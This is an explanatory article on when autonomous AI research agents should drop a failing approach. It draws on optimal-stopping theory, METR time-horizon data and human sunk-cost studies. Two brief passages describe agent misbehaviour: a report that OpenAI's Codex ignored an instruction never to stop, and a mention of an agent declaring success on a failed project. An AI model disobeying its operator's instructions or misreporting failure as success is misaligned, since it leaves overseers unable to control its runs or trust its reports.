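# When an autonomous research agent should abandon a failing line of inquiry

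## What does it mean for a research agent to abandon a line of inquiry?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments in a loop, without human direction at each step. It abandons a line of inquiry when it stops pursuing one approach to a research question, whether it then tries another approach or ends the project and reports that it did not succeed. Human researchers face the same choice, but they can usually consult colleagues or a supervisor. An agent that runs unattended for a night or a week has to decide for itself or follow a rule written before the run began.

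Some research agents work on open scientific problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built agents that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers. The best-known research agent has a much narrower and simpler task, which makes the loop easy to see.

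### The research loop

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program that lets a coding agent experiment overnight on the training of a language model (Karpathy, 2026). The agent changes the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. That allows about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night. The agent may edit only the file that contains the model and its training procedure, not the separate file that holds the data preparation and the test.

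The test yields a single number, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. The program computes it by adding up the model's prediction error over that text in natural-log units, then dividing by the number of bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. A lower number is better. According to a guide to the program by Verdent, a company that sells coding tools, the agent saves the new code as the baseline for the next experiment if the number falls. If the number stays level or rises, the agent restores the previous code.

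This loop has a rule for ending an experiment (five minutes) and a rule for rejecting its result (no improvement), but no rule for ending the project. The passage that Verdent quotes from the agent's plain-text instruction file forbids the agent to ask whether it should go on and, under the words "NEVER STOP", tells it to "continue working indefinitely until you are manually stopped". An article in Fortune (2026) described the same file as including a stopping criterion, which sets how long each loop runs and when the agent should stop and report. The five-minute limit fits the description of how long each loop runs, but the quoted passage contradicts the description of when the agent should stop.

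Such a loop can keep running after its yield has fallen a long way. Garry's List reproduces Karpathy's chart of a run in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments, or one for every 28 minutes of training. Verdent reports a longer run, of about two days, in which the agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or nearly three hours of training per improvement. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have counted improvements differently. But the keep-or-discard rule would work the same way at either rate, because it compares each new version with the best one so far, regardless of how long ago the last success came.

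The rule also makes it hard for the agent to change direction. Verdent points out that the agent cannot accept a temporary loss to set up a larger gain, because every change has to improve the score on its own. An untuned new approach will often score worse than an old one that has had fifty rounds of tuning, so the agent discards the new one after five minutes, even if tuning could have made it better.

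An instruction never to stop is still defensible for Karpathy's task. The owner is asleep, the graphics processor would otherwise sit idle, and the best version so far is saved, so a fruitless night costs little beyond electricity and model fees. The case is weaker when the agent is testing a hypothesis that may be false, because the most useful result may then be an early, well-supported negative report, which an agent told never to stop cannot deliver.

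Another loop called *autoresearch*, on Stanislav Jiricek's GitHub site, also runs until a human interrupts it, but under an added rule, the agent must find a new angle or search the literature when the score plateaus. The agent can therefore abandon an approach but not the whole project.

### The agent, its memory and its budgets

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, keeps its files and runs it in a loop. When the model writes a command to start a training run, the harness executes it and feeds the output back.

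The division between model and harness matters for stopping because the model may halt while the harness carries on. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of this sort used at Microsoft Research. The agent works in episodes, each of which ends when the agent halts on its own or reaches a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The harness then sends a short prompt to continue, and the next episode begins with all files and messages in place. The run ends only when the total budget is used up. Karpathy's loop relies instead on an instruction not to quit, which an agent can disobey. Verdent reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex did not follow it.

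An agent's memory consists of its conversation history and its workspace. The history is the running record of instructions, model output and tool results, which the model rereads at each step. The workspace is the set of files the agent has produced. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, on long runs the harness compacts the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Compaction leaves the files unchanged, but it may lose the reasons for a decision. If the summary omits why an approach failed, the agent may try it again, and if the summary omits a half-finished approach, the agent may stop working on it without deciding to.

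Many harnesses also let an agent start subagents. A subagent is another instance of a model, with its own history, that does part of the work and returns a report. The main agent may then have to judge an approach from that report, without having seen the experiments.

Three budgets limit a run: tokens, computing and clock time. Tokens cost money, whether the model uses them to read logs or write code. Computing is the processor time the experiments use, and clock time is how long the person who wants the answer has to wait. These budgets run down at different rates. An agent waiting for a training job uses computing and clock time but almost no tokens, while an agent rereading its notes uses tokens but little of the other two. Whether the agent can easily afford one more experiment therefore depends on which budget is scarce.

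### What an agent can drop, and what it can do instead

A line of inquiry here means one approach to a research question, pursued through several experiments. An agent abandons it by giving up the idea behind those experiments. Dropping a single experiment is a smaller and routine decision; 68 of the 83 changes in Karpathy's run were discarded. Dropping a project is a larger one, because the agent gives up the question itself, at least for that run.

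After a disappointing result, the agent has four options. Suppose it is trying to improve a language model, and its current hypothesis is that a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal weights, will work better than the old one.

| Action | What the agent keeps | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The hypothesis and the way of testing it | Only the next variant | Try the new optimiser at another learning rate |
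| Redesign | The hypothesis | The test | Train for an hour instead of five minutes, or repeat the comparison from several random starting points |
| Switch | The research question | The approach | Go back to the old optimiser and alter the model's architecture |
| Quit | The record of what it tried | The project's status, from open to ended | Report that no change beat the baseline |

Redesign has its own row because a failed experiment can mean the idea is wrong or the test was poor. For example, a five-minute run may be too short for a slow-starting optimiser to show its advantage. If the agent switches at that point, it drops an idea it never properly tested, but merely continuing would repeat the same uninformative test with other settings.

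The boundary between continuing and switching is less sharp than it appears in the table. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, asked Anthropic's Claude to write a file-compression program and improve it over ten iterations, at about $4 each. In the first iteration, the agent built a version of LZSS, a standard method that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. All nine later iterations added new code, but only to extend that method with further encoding techniques. Later experiments can reasonably be counted as part of the same line of inquiry if the failure of its basic idea would make them fail too. By that test, Smith's agent pursued one line of inquiry throughout.

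Smith cleared the conversation history before every iteration, so the agent was not following its earlier reasoning. It still received the existing code and a prompt to review that code and attempt another improvement, which is close to an instruction to continue. The case is a single run with one model. It does not show that another compression method would have done better, so continuing may have been correct.

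Several other events can be mistaken for quitting. An agent that runs out of tokens has made no decision about the research, and one that pauses to ask for permission has left the decision to someone else. An agent that declares success on a failed project has ended it, but quitting, as the term is used here, also requires reporting the failure.

### Quitting too late and quitting too early

An agent quits a line of inquiry too late if it continues after the expected gain no longer justifies the time and money required, and too early if it stops while the gain still justifies them. Whether the gain justifies them depends partly on the outside option, which is the value of the best other use of the remaining time and money.

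Suppose another day on an approach costs $100 and success would be worth $1,000. If the chance of success that day is 5%, the expected return is $50, so an agent that continues loses $50 on average. If a rival approach has a 20% chance of the same success for the same $100, its expected return is $200, or $100 after costs, and an agent that stays with the first approach also gives up that $100 each day. But if the first approach has a 30% chance, an agent that switches to the rival gives up $100 of expected value, even if the previous three days produced nothing.

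Both definitions depend on what the evidence supported at the time, so the outcome alone cannot settle whether the agent erred. An approach with a 5% chance of success works one time in twenty, even if pursuing it was a poor bet. Similarly, a failure does not prove that the agent should have stopped sooner.

An agent that quits too late uses up its budgets and delays whatever it would have done next. It also risks a false positive, because every additional variant it tries against the same test is another chance for a useless change to pass by luck. An agent that quits too early forfeits a result that more work might have produced. If it tested an approach badly but reports that the approach does not work, people and other agents who read the report may avoid the approach too.

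An owner can also notice more easily that an agent ran too long than that it quit too early. An overlong run leaves a bill and a log full of flat scores, but a premature exit usually leaves no evidence because nobody carries out the experiments the agent skipped. Flat scores are also an unreliable cue for the agent, since they may mean that no further improvement is possible on the task or only that the current approach can't improve further. Cai and colleagues found that separate runs of one agent on the same task can level off at quite different scores.

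### Why the question has become practical

When agents could work for only a few minutes, a person checked the result before much money had been spent. METR, an evaluation organisation, tracks how much this has changed with a measure called the time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, rates each task by how long it takes skilled people, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon is measured in human working time, and an agent may take more or less time than a person on the same task.

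A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, at about one hour and that of the later Claude Opus 4.5 at over five hours. It puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. As the horizon lengthens, each failure on a task of that length can consume more work before anyone notices it.

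The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The discrepancy with work inside companies is larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, agents start to fail on much shorter tasks than METR's figures imply, so failing lines of inquiry are a more common problem.

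OpenAI's own results support this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. It also reports that top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Single runs cost less but can be long. Cai and colleagues' runs had budgets equivalent to $60 to $1,000 of model usage, and the longest lasted 107 hours.

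For now, people at the leading companies still make the larger decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. During such a task, though, an agent may try and drop several approaches before a person sees any of them. Feedback on these choices is scarce. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm and where reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which calls for this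 kind of judgement, its staff rated none of the designs useful.

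## When does the theory of optimal stopping say to give up?

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that studies when to end a process that is costly to continue. In its simplest model of research, a researcher repeats experiments on one approach until one succeeds or continuing no longer seems worthwhile. The approach is workable with probability p. If it is workable, each experiment succeeds with probability q; otherwise, every experiment fails. Each experiment costs c, a success is worth V, and giving up yields an outside option worth W. All three amounts must be in the same unit, so c combines tokens, computing and clock time, plus any value the outside option loses through delay.

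### The basic rule

Suppose the researcher is considering exactly one more experiment and will stop after it, whatever the result. With probability pq the experiment succeeds and brings V. Otherwise the researcher falls back on W. The expected payoff is therefore pqV + (1 − pq)W − c, while stopping at once yields W. The experiment is worth running if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

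pq(V − W) > c

The rule contains V − W rather than V because a researcher who answers the question no longer needs the alternative way of answering it. If the alternative is a different question, the researcher would take it up even after a success, so W drops out of the rule, except for the value lost by delaying work on that question.

Past spending does not appear in the rule. The money is gone whether the researcher continues or stops, so it would add the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Earlier experiments still matter because their results change p, and because they may have left code or data that makes the next experiment cheaper or more likely to succeed. But if two approaches have the same prospects from here on, the rule gives the same answer for both, even if one has cost $1,000 and the other $10.

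Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence. If p₀ is the probability at the start, then after n failures:

p = p₀(1 − q)ⁿ / (p₀(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p₀)

The numerator is the probability that the approach is workable and has failed n times. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the approach was never workable.

In this example, p₀ = 0.4, q = 0.2, c = 1 and V = 20. Rearranging the rule shows that another experiment is worthwhile when the outside option W is less than V − c/(pq). The last column of the table lists this limit.

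| Failures so far | Chance that the approach is workable | Expected return on the next experiment if W = 0 | Largest W at which continuing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.86 | none |

With no outside option, the researcher stops after four failures, because the next experiment would cost 1 and return only 0.86. With an outside option worth 5, the researcher stops after two failures.

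A researcher who follows this rule will still abandon some workable approaches. With W = 0, the four experiments produce a success 24% of the time. In another 16% of cases, the approach is workable but all four experiments fail, and the researcher drops it. About one in five abandoned approaches would have worked eventually, even though every decision to stop was correct.

### When the test is weak

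Now suppose q is 0.05 instead of 0.2, perhaps because each training run is too short to show the effect. Even before the first failure, an experiment's expected return is only 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.4, which is less than its cost of 1, so the researcher should not run it. Four failures would also be almost no evidence against the idea. They would lower p only from 0.40 to 0.35, whereas four failures with q at 0.2 would cut it nearly in half.

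A redesign that raises q to 0.2 makes the approach worth pursuing again. The researcher would then be willing to run up to four experiments, whose expected net gains, each weighted by the chance of getting that far, are 0.60, 0.36, 0.17 and 0.01. The redesign is therefore worth about 1.14 at the outset, and the researcher should spend no more than that on it. After four failures of the weak test, the same redesign is worth only about 0.63, and the researcher has also spent 4 units on experiments that were never worth running. If the outside option is worth 5, the redesign at the outset adds only 0.24 to it, so switching is better unless the redesign takes less than 0.24 units.

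### Why one step ahead is usually enough, and when it is not

The rule depends only on the next experiment, even though a researcher can run many. In this model, if the next experiment is not worth running on its own, a series of experiments is not worth running either, because a success ends the work and a failure lowers p, which makes the following experiment even less worthwhile.

The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the general condition under which the one-stage look-ahead rule is optimal. This rule stops as soon as the reward for stopping is at least the expected reward for continuing one more stage and then stopping. A problem is monotone if, once the rule calls for stopping, it would also do so at every later stage, whatever the researcher observes in between. The rule is optimal in any monotone problem with a limited number of stages. With unlimited stages,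 the result also requires that the value of the problem cut off at stage T approach the full value as T grows. The research model meets this requirement because the chance that the first success comes after stage T shrinks to zero as T grows.

Outside monotone problems, a researcher who follows the one-stage rule may quit too early but, given correct estimates, never too late. Looking only one step ahead, the researcher might miss a longer plan that does better than stopping. But when the rule favors continuing, continuing is right, because at least one plan that continues does no worse than stopping.

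This can happen with an experiment that gathers information but has no chance of winning the prize. Suppose that in the example, after four failures, with p at 0.21 and W = 0, the researcher could run a diagnostic test, also costing 1, that would reveal for certain whether the approach is workable. Judged only one step ahead, the test is a loss of 1. But 21% of the time it shows that the approach works, and the researcher can then continue until it succeeds, which on average takes five experiments and leaves a net gain of 15. The test is therefore worth 0.21 × 15 − 1, or about 2.2. At the start, when p was 0.4, it would have been worth 5, more than four times as much as going straight to the experiments.

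In a less obvious case from the textbook chapter, a statistician estimates how often a rare event occurs. The statistician expects about one event per hundred observations, and each observation has a small cost. One or two observations would not provide enough information to justify their cost. But it is worthwhile to take one observation and then, only if the event occurs, forty more. A pilot study can be justified in the same way if an unlikely result would make a long study worthwhile.

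### Projects whose prospects can recover

The problem also stops being monotone when an approach can become more attractive for reasons unrelated to its own experiments. For example, computing may get cheaper, a better model may become available, or someone else may publish a result the approach needs. An approach that is not worth another experiment today may then be worth one next month, and the value of being able to resume it is called the option value of waiting.

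Suppose that after the four failures there is a 30% chance that the cost of an experiment will halve to 0.5 next month. At that cost, the researcher should continue as long as p exceeds 0.125, and the resumed project would be worth about 0.65. The right to resume it is worth 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.2, today.

This justifies keeping the project available but not running more experiments. If shelving the files uses no resources, the best choice is to stop experimenting and wait. If keeping the data and software usable does take resources, the researcher should spend up to 0.2 on it. Continuing at a loss makes sense only if stopping would destroy the option to resume and the loss is smaller than that option's value. Shelving usually takes few resources for an agent that saves its workspace and writes down why it stopped, so "it may still turn out well" is a weak argument for another experiment.

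### A success that opens a stream of payoffs

Many research successes are valuable mainly because of what they lead to. A working method, for example, can produce one result after another. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses this case. A bandit is a choice among options with uncertain payoffs, named after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. In the paper's model, a safe option pays a steady amount s per unit of time. A risky option is either bad and never pays, or good and pays lump sums at random times. These arrive at rate λ and total g per unit of time on average, where g is larger than s. "Exponential" refers to the distribution of the waiting time until the first lump sum.

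While nothing arrives, the belief p that the risky option is good declines at the rate λp(1 − p). The first payment raises it to 1. A researcher who compares only current payoffs would switch to the safe option once p falls below s/g. Keller and colleagues show that the optimal cut-off for a single researcher is lower. With discount rate r and μ = r/λ, it is:

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Suppose, with numbers close to the earlier example, that the safe option yields 1 per period and a good risky option yields 20 every five periods on average, so that g = 4. With a discount rate of 10% per period, the short-sighted cut-off is 25% and the optimal one is 10%. Starting from p = 0.4, the short-sighted researcher gives up after about 3.5 periods without a success, while the optimal policy is to continue for about nine.

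The short-sighted researcher's error is to set V too low. If the researcher includes the whole stream of later payments in the value of a first success, the one-step comparison gives the same 10% cut-off. A research agent must likewise include in V what a result would make possible afterwards. If it values an experiment only by the immediate change in its score, it will undervalue an approach whose first success would open up many others.

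The same paper considers several researchers who try the same risky option and see each other's results. If four of them maximise their joint payoff in the example above, they should continue until p falls to 3.6%, because a success benefits all four. If each considers only their own payoff, they are tempted to leave the experimenting to the others. In the symmetric equilibrium, all experimentation ends at 10%, the same point at which a lone researcher would stop, however many researchers there are.

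### Choosing among several directions

So far W has been a fixed number. In practice it is often the value of another approach, which the researcher could try first, second or not at all. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a basic version of this problem. A searcher faces a set of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and probability distribution for the reward inside. The searcher opens them one at a time and keeps only the best reward found.

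Weitzman's example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. One technology, alpha, costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The other, omega, costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the department should develop omega first, because that order is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

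Omega should be opened first because a success with it would end the search and save the cost of alpha, while alpha remains available if omega fails. Weitzman assigns each box a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Omega's is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8. The optimal policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation price until the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

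For a box that contains a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the reservation price without discounting is R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening the box. If all boxes offer the same reward, the searcher should start with the one with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. If the rewards differ, the formula favours long shots. A 10% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 20, each at a cost of 1, both have an expected net gain of 9, but their reservation prices are 90 and 18. Bad outcomes do not count against the long shot in this ordering, because the searcher can still open the other box afterwards.

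Unlike a box, which is opened all at once, a line of inquiry proceeds one experiment at a time, and the researcher can stop partway through. Weitzman lists this among the features that his model leaves out, but the Gittins index covers it. A project's index is the value of the outside option at which a researcher would be indifferent between giving the project up now and working on it a little longer, with the right to stop at any later point. At each step, the researcher works on the project with the highest index. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (Heckman, 2021) presents the job-search problem as a special case with a single project, in which the only question is when to stop.

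In the running example, the index is the last column of the table. It starts at 7.5 and falls to 5.6, 3.3 and 0.4 with successive failures. Suppose a second, independent approach to the same question has the same costs and prize but only a one-in-three chance of being workable. Its index starts at 5.0, drops to 2.5 after one failure and turns negative after two. The researcher should run two experiments on the first approach, then one on the second, one on the first, one on the second and one on the first. If all six fail, the researcher should quit.

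So under the index rule, the researcher returns to a shelved approach because its rival has become less attractive, even though the shelved approach has not improved. The rule assumes that switching takes no time or effort. An agent that has to reread old files or rebuild an experimental set-up each time should switch less often than the rule prescribes.

### When failures on one approach bear on another

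The index treats each project separately, which is correct only if work on one reveals nothing about the others. Research often violates this condition. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies a researcher who can invent a new approach at any time for a fixed cost. Each approach is valid or flawed, independently of the rest, and a valid one produces a breakthrough sooner on an easy problem than on a hard one.

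If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the Gittins index applies. The best policy is to work on each approach for the same length of time, then invent another and never return to the old ones, because a new approach always looks better than one that has already failed for that long. This time is longer when new approaches take more effort to invent and shorter when valid approaches succeed sooner.

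The optimal policy changes if the difficulty is unknown, because a failure can then mean either that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. After a second approach fails, the researcher has more reason to think that the problem is hard. The first failure is then weaker evidence against the first approach, and a third approach is less appealing. The researcher therefore divides effort between the first two before inventing another. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the researcher works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then splits effort between them until 2.25. The researcher starts each later approach only after a longer period of failure on all the earlier ones.

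The shift in belief can be small. Suppose an approach is as likely to be valid as not, the problem is as likely to be easy as hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. After one unit of failed effort on the first approach, the chance that it is valid is 20.1%. By Wu's formula, another unit of failed effort on a second approach raises the chance that the first is valid to 20.8%. So when an agent returns to an old approach, it is partly because a new one looks unpromising.

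In Wu's model, the researcher never stops inventing approaches as long as even a hard problem can be solved. But the researcher pays a fee only for new ideas, and effort takes only time. The result should not be applied to an agent that pays for every experiment, because repeated failure can then make quitting the best choice.

Other links between approaches lead to other policies. Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, assumes that exactly one of two projects can succeed, so each failure on one raises the chance that the other will succeed. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), the failure of some projects carries information about the chance that any of the remaining ones will succeed. Simple rules can still be optimal when a searcher learns about the alternatives along the way. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows this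 for reservation prices under a large class of learning processes.

### When the only alternative is to look for a new idea

A researcher who drops an approach often has no other one ready and must look for one. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) analyses this situation. In its model, the alternative to continuing is a search that eventually finds another project, whose prospects are also uncertain.

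They find that the best time to give up comes later if projects are more likely to succeed at the outset, and sooner if new projects arrive faster or successful projects finish faster. It also comes later if hopeless projects tend to fail visibly, presumably because a project's survival is then evidence that it can succeed. More surprisingly, a higher discount rate also lengthens the time spent on a project, partly because impatience reduces the value of a replacement that the researcher has yet to find.

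According to INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, a plain-language account of the same work from Tsetlin's business school, the chance of success has little effect on the best stopping time when that chance is below about 50%. Researchers mainly need to know how quickly they find new projects and how quickly they usually complete successful ones.

This seems to contradict the basic rule, in which p is central, but the two cases assume different outside options. If W is fixed, a lower chance of success makes staying less attractive and leaves the alternative unchanged. If the alternative is another project from the same pool, a lower chance of success reduces the value of both. When the chance is small, halving it roughly halves the value of both staying and switching, so the stopping time hardly changes. When the chance is high, the two values no longer change in proportion,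 because a current project that was very likely to be workable remains promising even after many failures.

Suppose q is still 0.2 and finding a new idea takes as long as five experiments. To get the most successes per unit of time, a researcher should give each idea six experiments if the chance that it is workable is 10%, seven if it is 50%, and twelve if it is 90%. With a fixed outside option of zero, by contrast, the earlier example calls for no experiments if p₀ is 0.2 and five if it is 0.5. The speed of search matters more. If finding a new idea takes as long as two experiments instead of five, the best number at a 20% chance drops from six to four.

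A short search for a new idea favours giving up quickly. The search lasts until the agent has an idea that is as promising as the last one and ready to test. A language model can list new ideas in seconds, but if writing and debugging the code for a new approach takes hours, those hours are part of the search.

### What the theory takes as given

The calculations above assume that p, q, V and the alternatives are known, but a researcher working on a new question is uncertain about all of them. Failed experiments alone cannot show whether the idea is bad or the test is weak, and the decision depends heavily on which it is. In the running example with W = 0, a researcher who puts q at 0.1 instead of 0.2 should never start, because p would have to exceed 0.5 to make starting worthwhile. Estimating q requires evidence from outside the failed experiments, such as a check of whether the same test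 can detect an effect already known to exist. Treating q as constant is also a simplification. Early experiments may fail because of bugs, and separate attempts at the same approach may differ by luck, so starting that approach afresh may do better than continuing or switching to another.

Records of many similar projects make it possible to estimate these quantities. In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018) fitted a model of experimentation to proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They estimate that 60% of the proposals were publishable, but that only a third of the good ideas survived review. More experienced authors learned faster whether their ideas were good. An agent could build a similar record from hundreds of runs on comparable tasks, and a developer could train a model on that record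 to decide when to give up without calculating p or q. Neither the record nor the model would be much help with the first project of its kind.

V is even harder to estimate, because the value of a result may depend on uses that nobody has thought of yet. In the example, a researcher who puts V at 40 instead of 20 should stop after seven failures instead of four. The basic rule also leaves out the value of a well-supported negative result. One more failure of a strong test can add to that value, even though it doesn't yield V.

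The list of alternatives is never complete, because a researcher cannot compare approaches they have not thought of. An agent that sees no alternative in effect sets W to zero. In the example, it would then run four experiments, even if it had overlooked an approach worth 5 and should therefore stop after two.

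## Why do people carry on with failing projects, and do language models do the same?

Under the stopping rule, money already spent does not affect whether to continue. Many people give it weight anyway, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. Escalation of commitment is a broader term for putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in or decided, so it also covers people who continue to defend an earlier choice. Language models may have learned this habit from the human-written text they were trained on.

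### Two classic studies

The management scholar Barry Staw first described escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). About 240 students played a finance executive at a struggling company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. In each half, some students then read that the funded division had recovered over the next five years while the other declined, and the rest read the reverse. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

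*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, after bad news, students who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, into the division they had picked. After good news, they put in 46.0%, or about $9 million. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the first choice. Staw attributed the result to self-justification, in which people who have made a bad decision invest more in it to prove that it was right.

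Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, focused on money already spent. In one vignette, participants imagine they have paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expect to enjoy more. They then find that both trips fall on the same weekend and that they can't return or resell either ticket. Just over half chose the more expensive Michigan trip.

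Another vignette is closer to research. A company president must decide whether to spend the last $1 million of a research budget on a plane that radar cannot detect, although a competitor already sells a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 85% of respondents chose to spend the money, compared with 17% when an employee had just proposed it.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real purchases. They randomly assigned sixty people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each of the discount groups. All of them held the same tickets to the same plays, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they used. In the second half of the season, the difference was no longer significant.

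### Which causes hold up

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Armstrong and colleagues obtained the original materials, changed the subject from R&D to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. On average, the students put 54.1% of the new money into their original division after bad news and 55.2% after good news. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), used a Polish translation of Staw's own vignette and also had 365 participants. Responsibility made no difference, and people gave more to whichever division was doing better.

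Later evidence is more favourable to Staw. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the original result. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) redesigned the experiment to meet the standards of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss.

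Armstrong and colleagues also doubt that Staw's students made a mistake. The case materials list past sales and earnings but not the expected return on new investment, so a student could defend either choice. In the bad-news version, the other division recovered without the extra $10 million, which is some reason to think the failing one needed money more. In one of Armstrong's experiments, 61% of the students said they wanted more information.

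Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis that pooled results to give a better picture of the causes than any single experiment could. On average, people escalated more when they were personally responsible for the first decision, had already spent more money and time, were closer to completion, or were less certain about the decision. They escalated less when they had information about other uses of the money. These average effects may be overstated if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no effect.

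People responsible for choosing a project may keep investing in it simply because they prefer it, rather than to justify themselves. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who chose an option usually prefer it, whereas people who inherit it are a mix of supporters and opponents. In their two experiments, people who inherited the option and preferred it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. Responsibility had no further effect once the analysis accounted for preference.

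Closeness to completion is often a good reason to continue, because less remains to be done. Many experiments don't separate it from past spending. In the radar vignette, the company that has spent $9 million needs only $1 million more to finish its plane, while the company with a new proposal may get much less for the same sum. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two factors separately and found that closeness to completion affected people's decisions, while the amount already spent had little effect.

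People can explain a failure away more easily when its meaning is uncertain. When failures are easy to interpret, people can become less willing to continue as they spend more. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) asked petroleum geologists whether to drill another well after a series of dry ones. The more dry wells there had been, the less willing the geologists were to continue, even though each well had added to the sunk cost. A failed experiment is like a dry well if the test was good enough to detect a real effect. If the test was weak, the failure is closer to the ambiguous sales figures in Staw's case.

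Avoiding bad news does not seem to be why people persist with failing projects. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) found no bias in the information people looked for after their first decision had turned out badly.

Real projects usually combine several of these causes. The Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island was originally estimated to cost about $70 million, but it eventually cost over $6 billion and never operated commercially. By the later stages, its managers had a large sunk cost, a nearly finished plant and their own earlier decisions to defend, so we can't tell from this case which of these kept the project going.

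Past spending can also make people quit too early. Heath (1995) found that people set a mental budget for a project and tend to stop when they have used it up, even if spending more would be worthwhile. A research agent with a fixed allowance for each approach would make the same error if it treated running out as evidence against the approach.

### When past spending is a good reason to continue

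McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that much of this behaviour is rational. They argue that past spending can bear on a decision because it carries information about the project's prospects, affects the decision-maker's reputation, and reduces the money and time left for anything else.

The argument from information works when a project has a limited number of steps. Suppose a researcher has a list of ten settings to test, at a cost of 1 each. There is a 40% chance that exactly one of them works, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Success is worth 20, and stopping is worth 0. Each failure lowers the chance that the list contains a working setting, but it also shortens the list, so the next test is more likely to succeed than the last one was.

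| Failures so far | Chance that a working setting remains | Chance that the next test succeeds | Expected net gain from working through the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 25% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0.25 |

A researcher should not start this project, but one who has already run two tests should finish it, because only eight are left. The researcher would do the same if someone else had paid for the first two, so continuing is not a sunk-cost error, though it may look like one to an observer.

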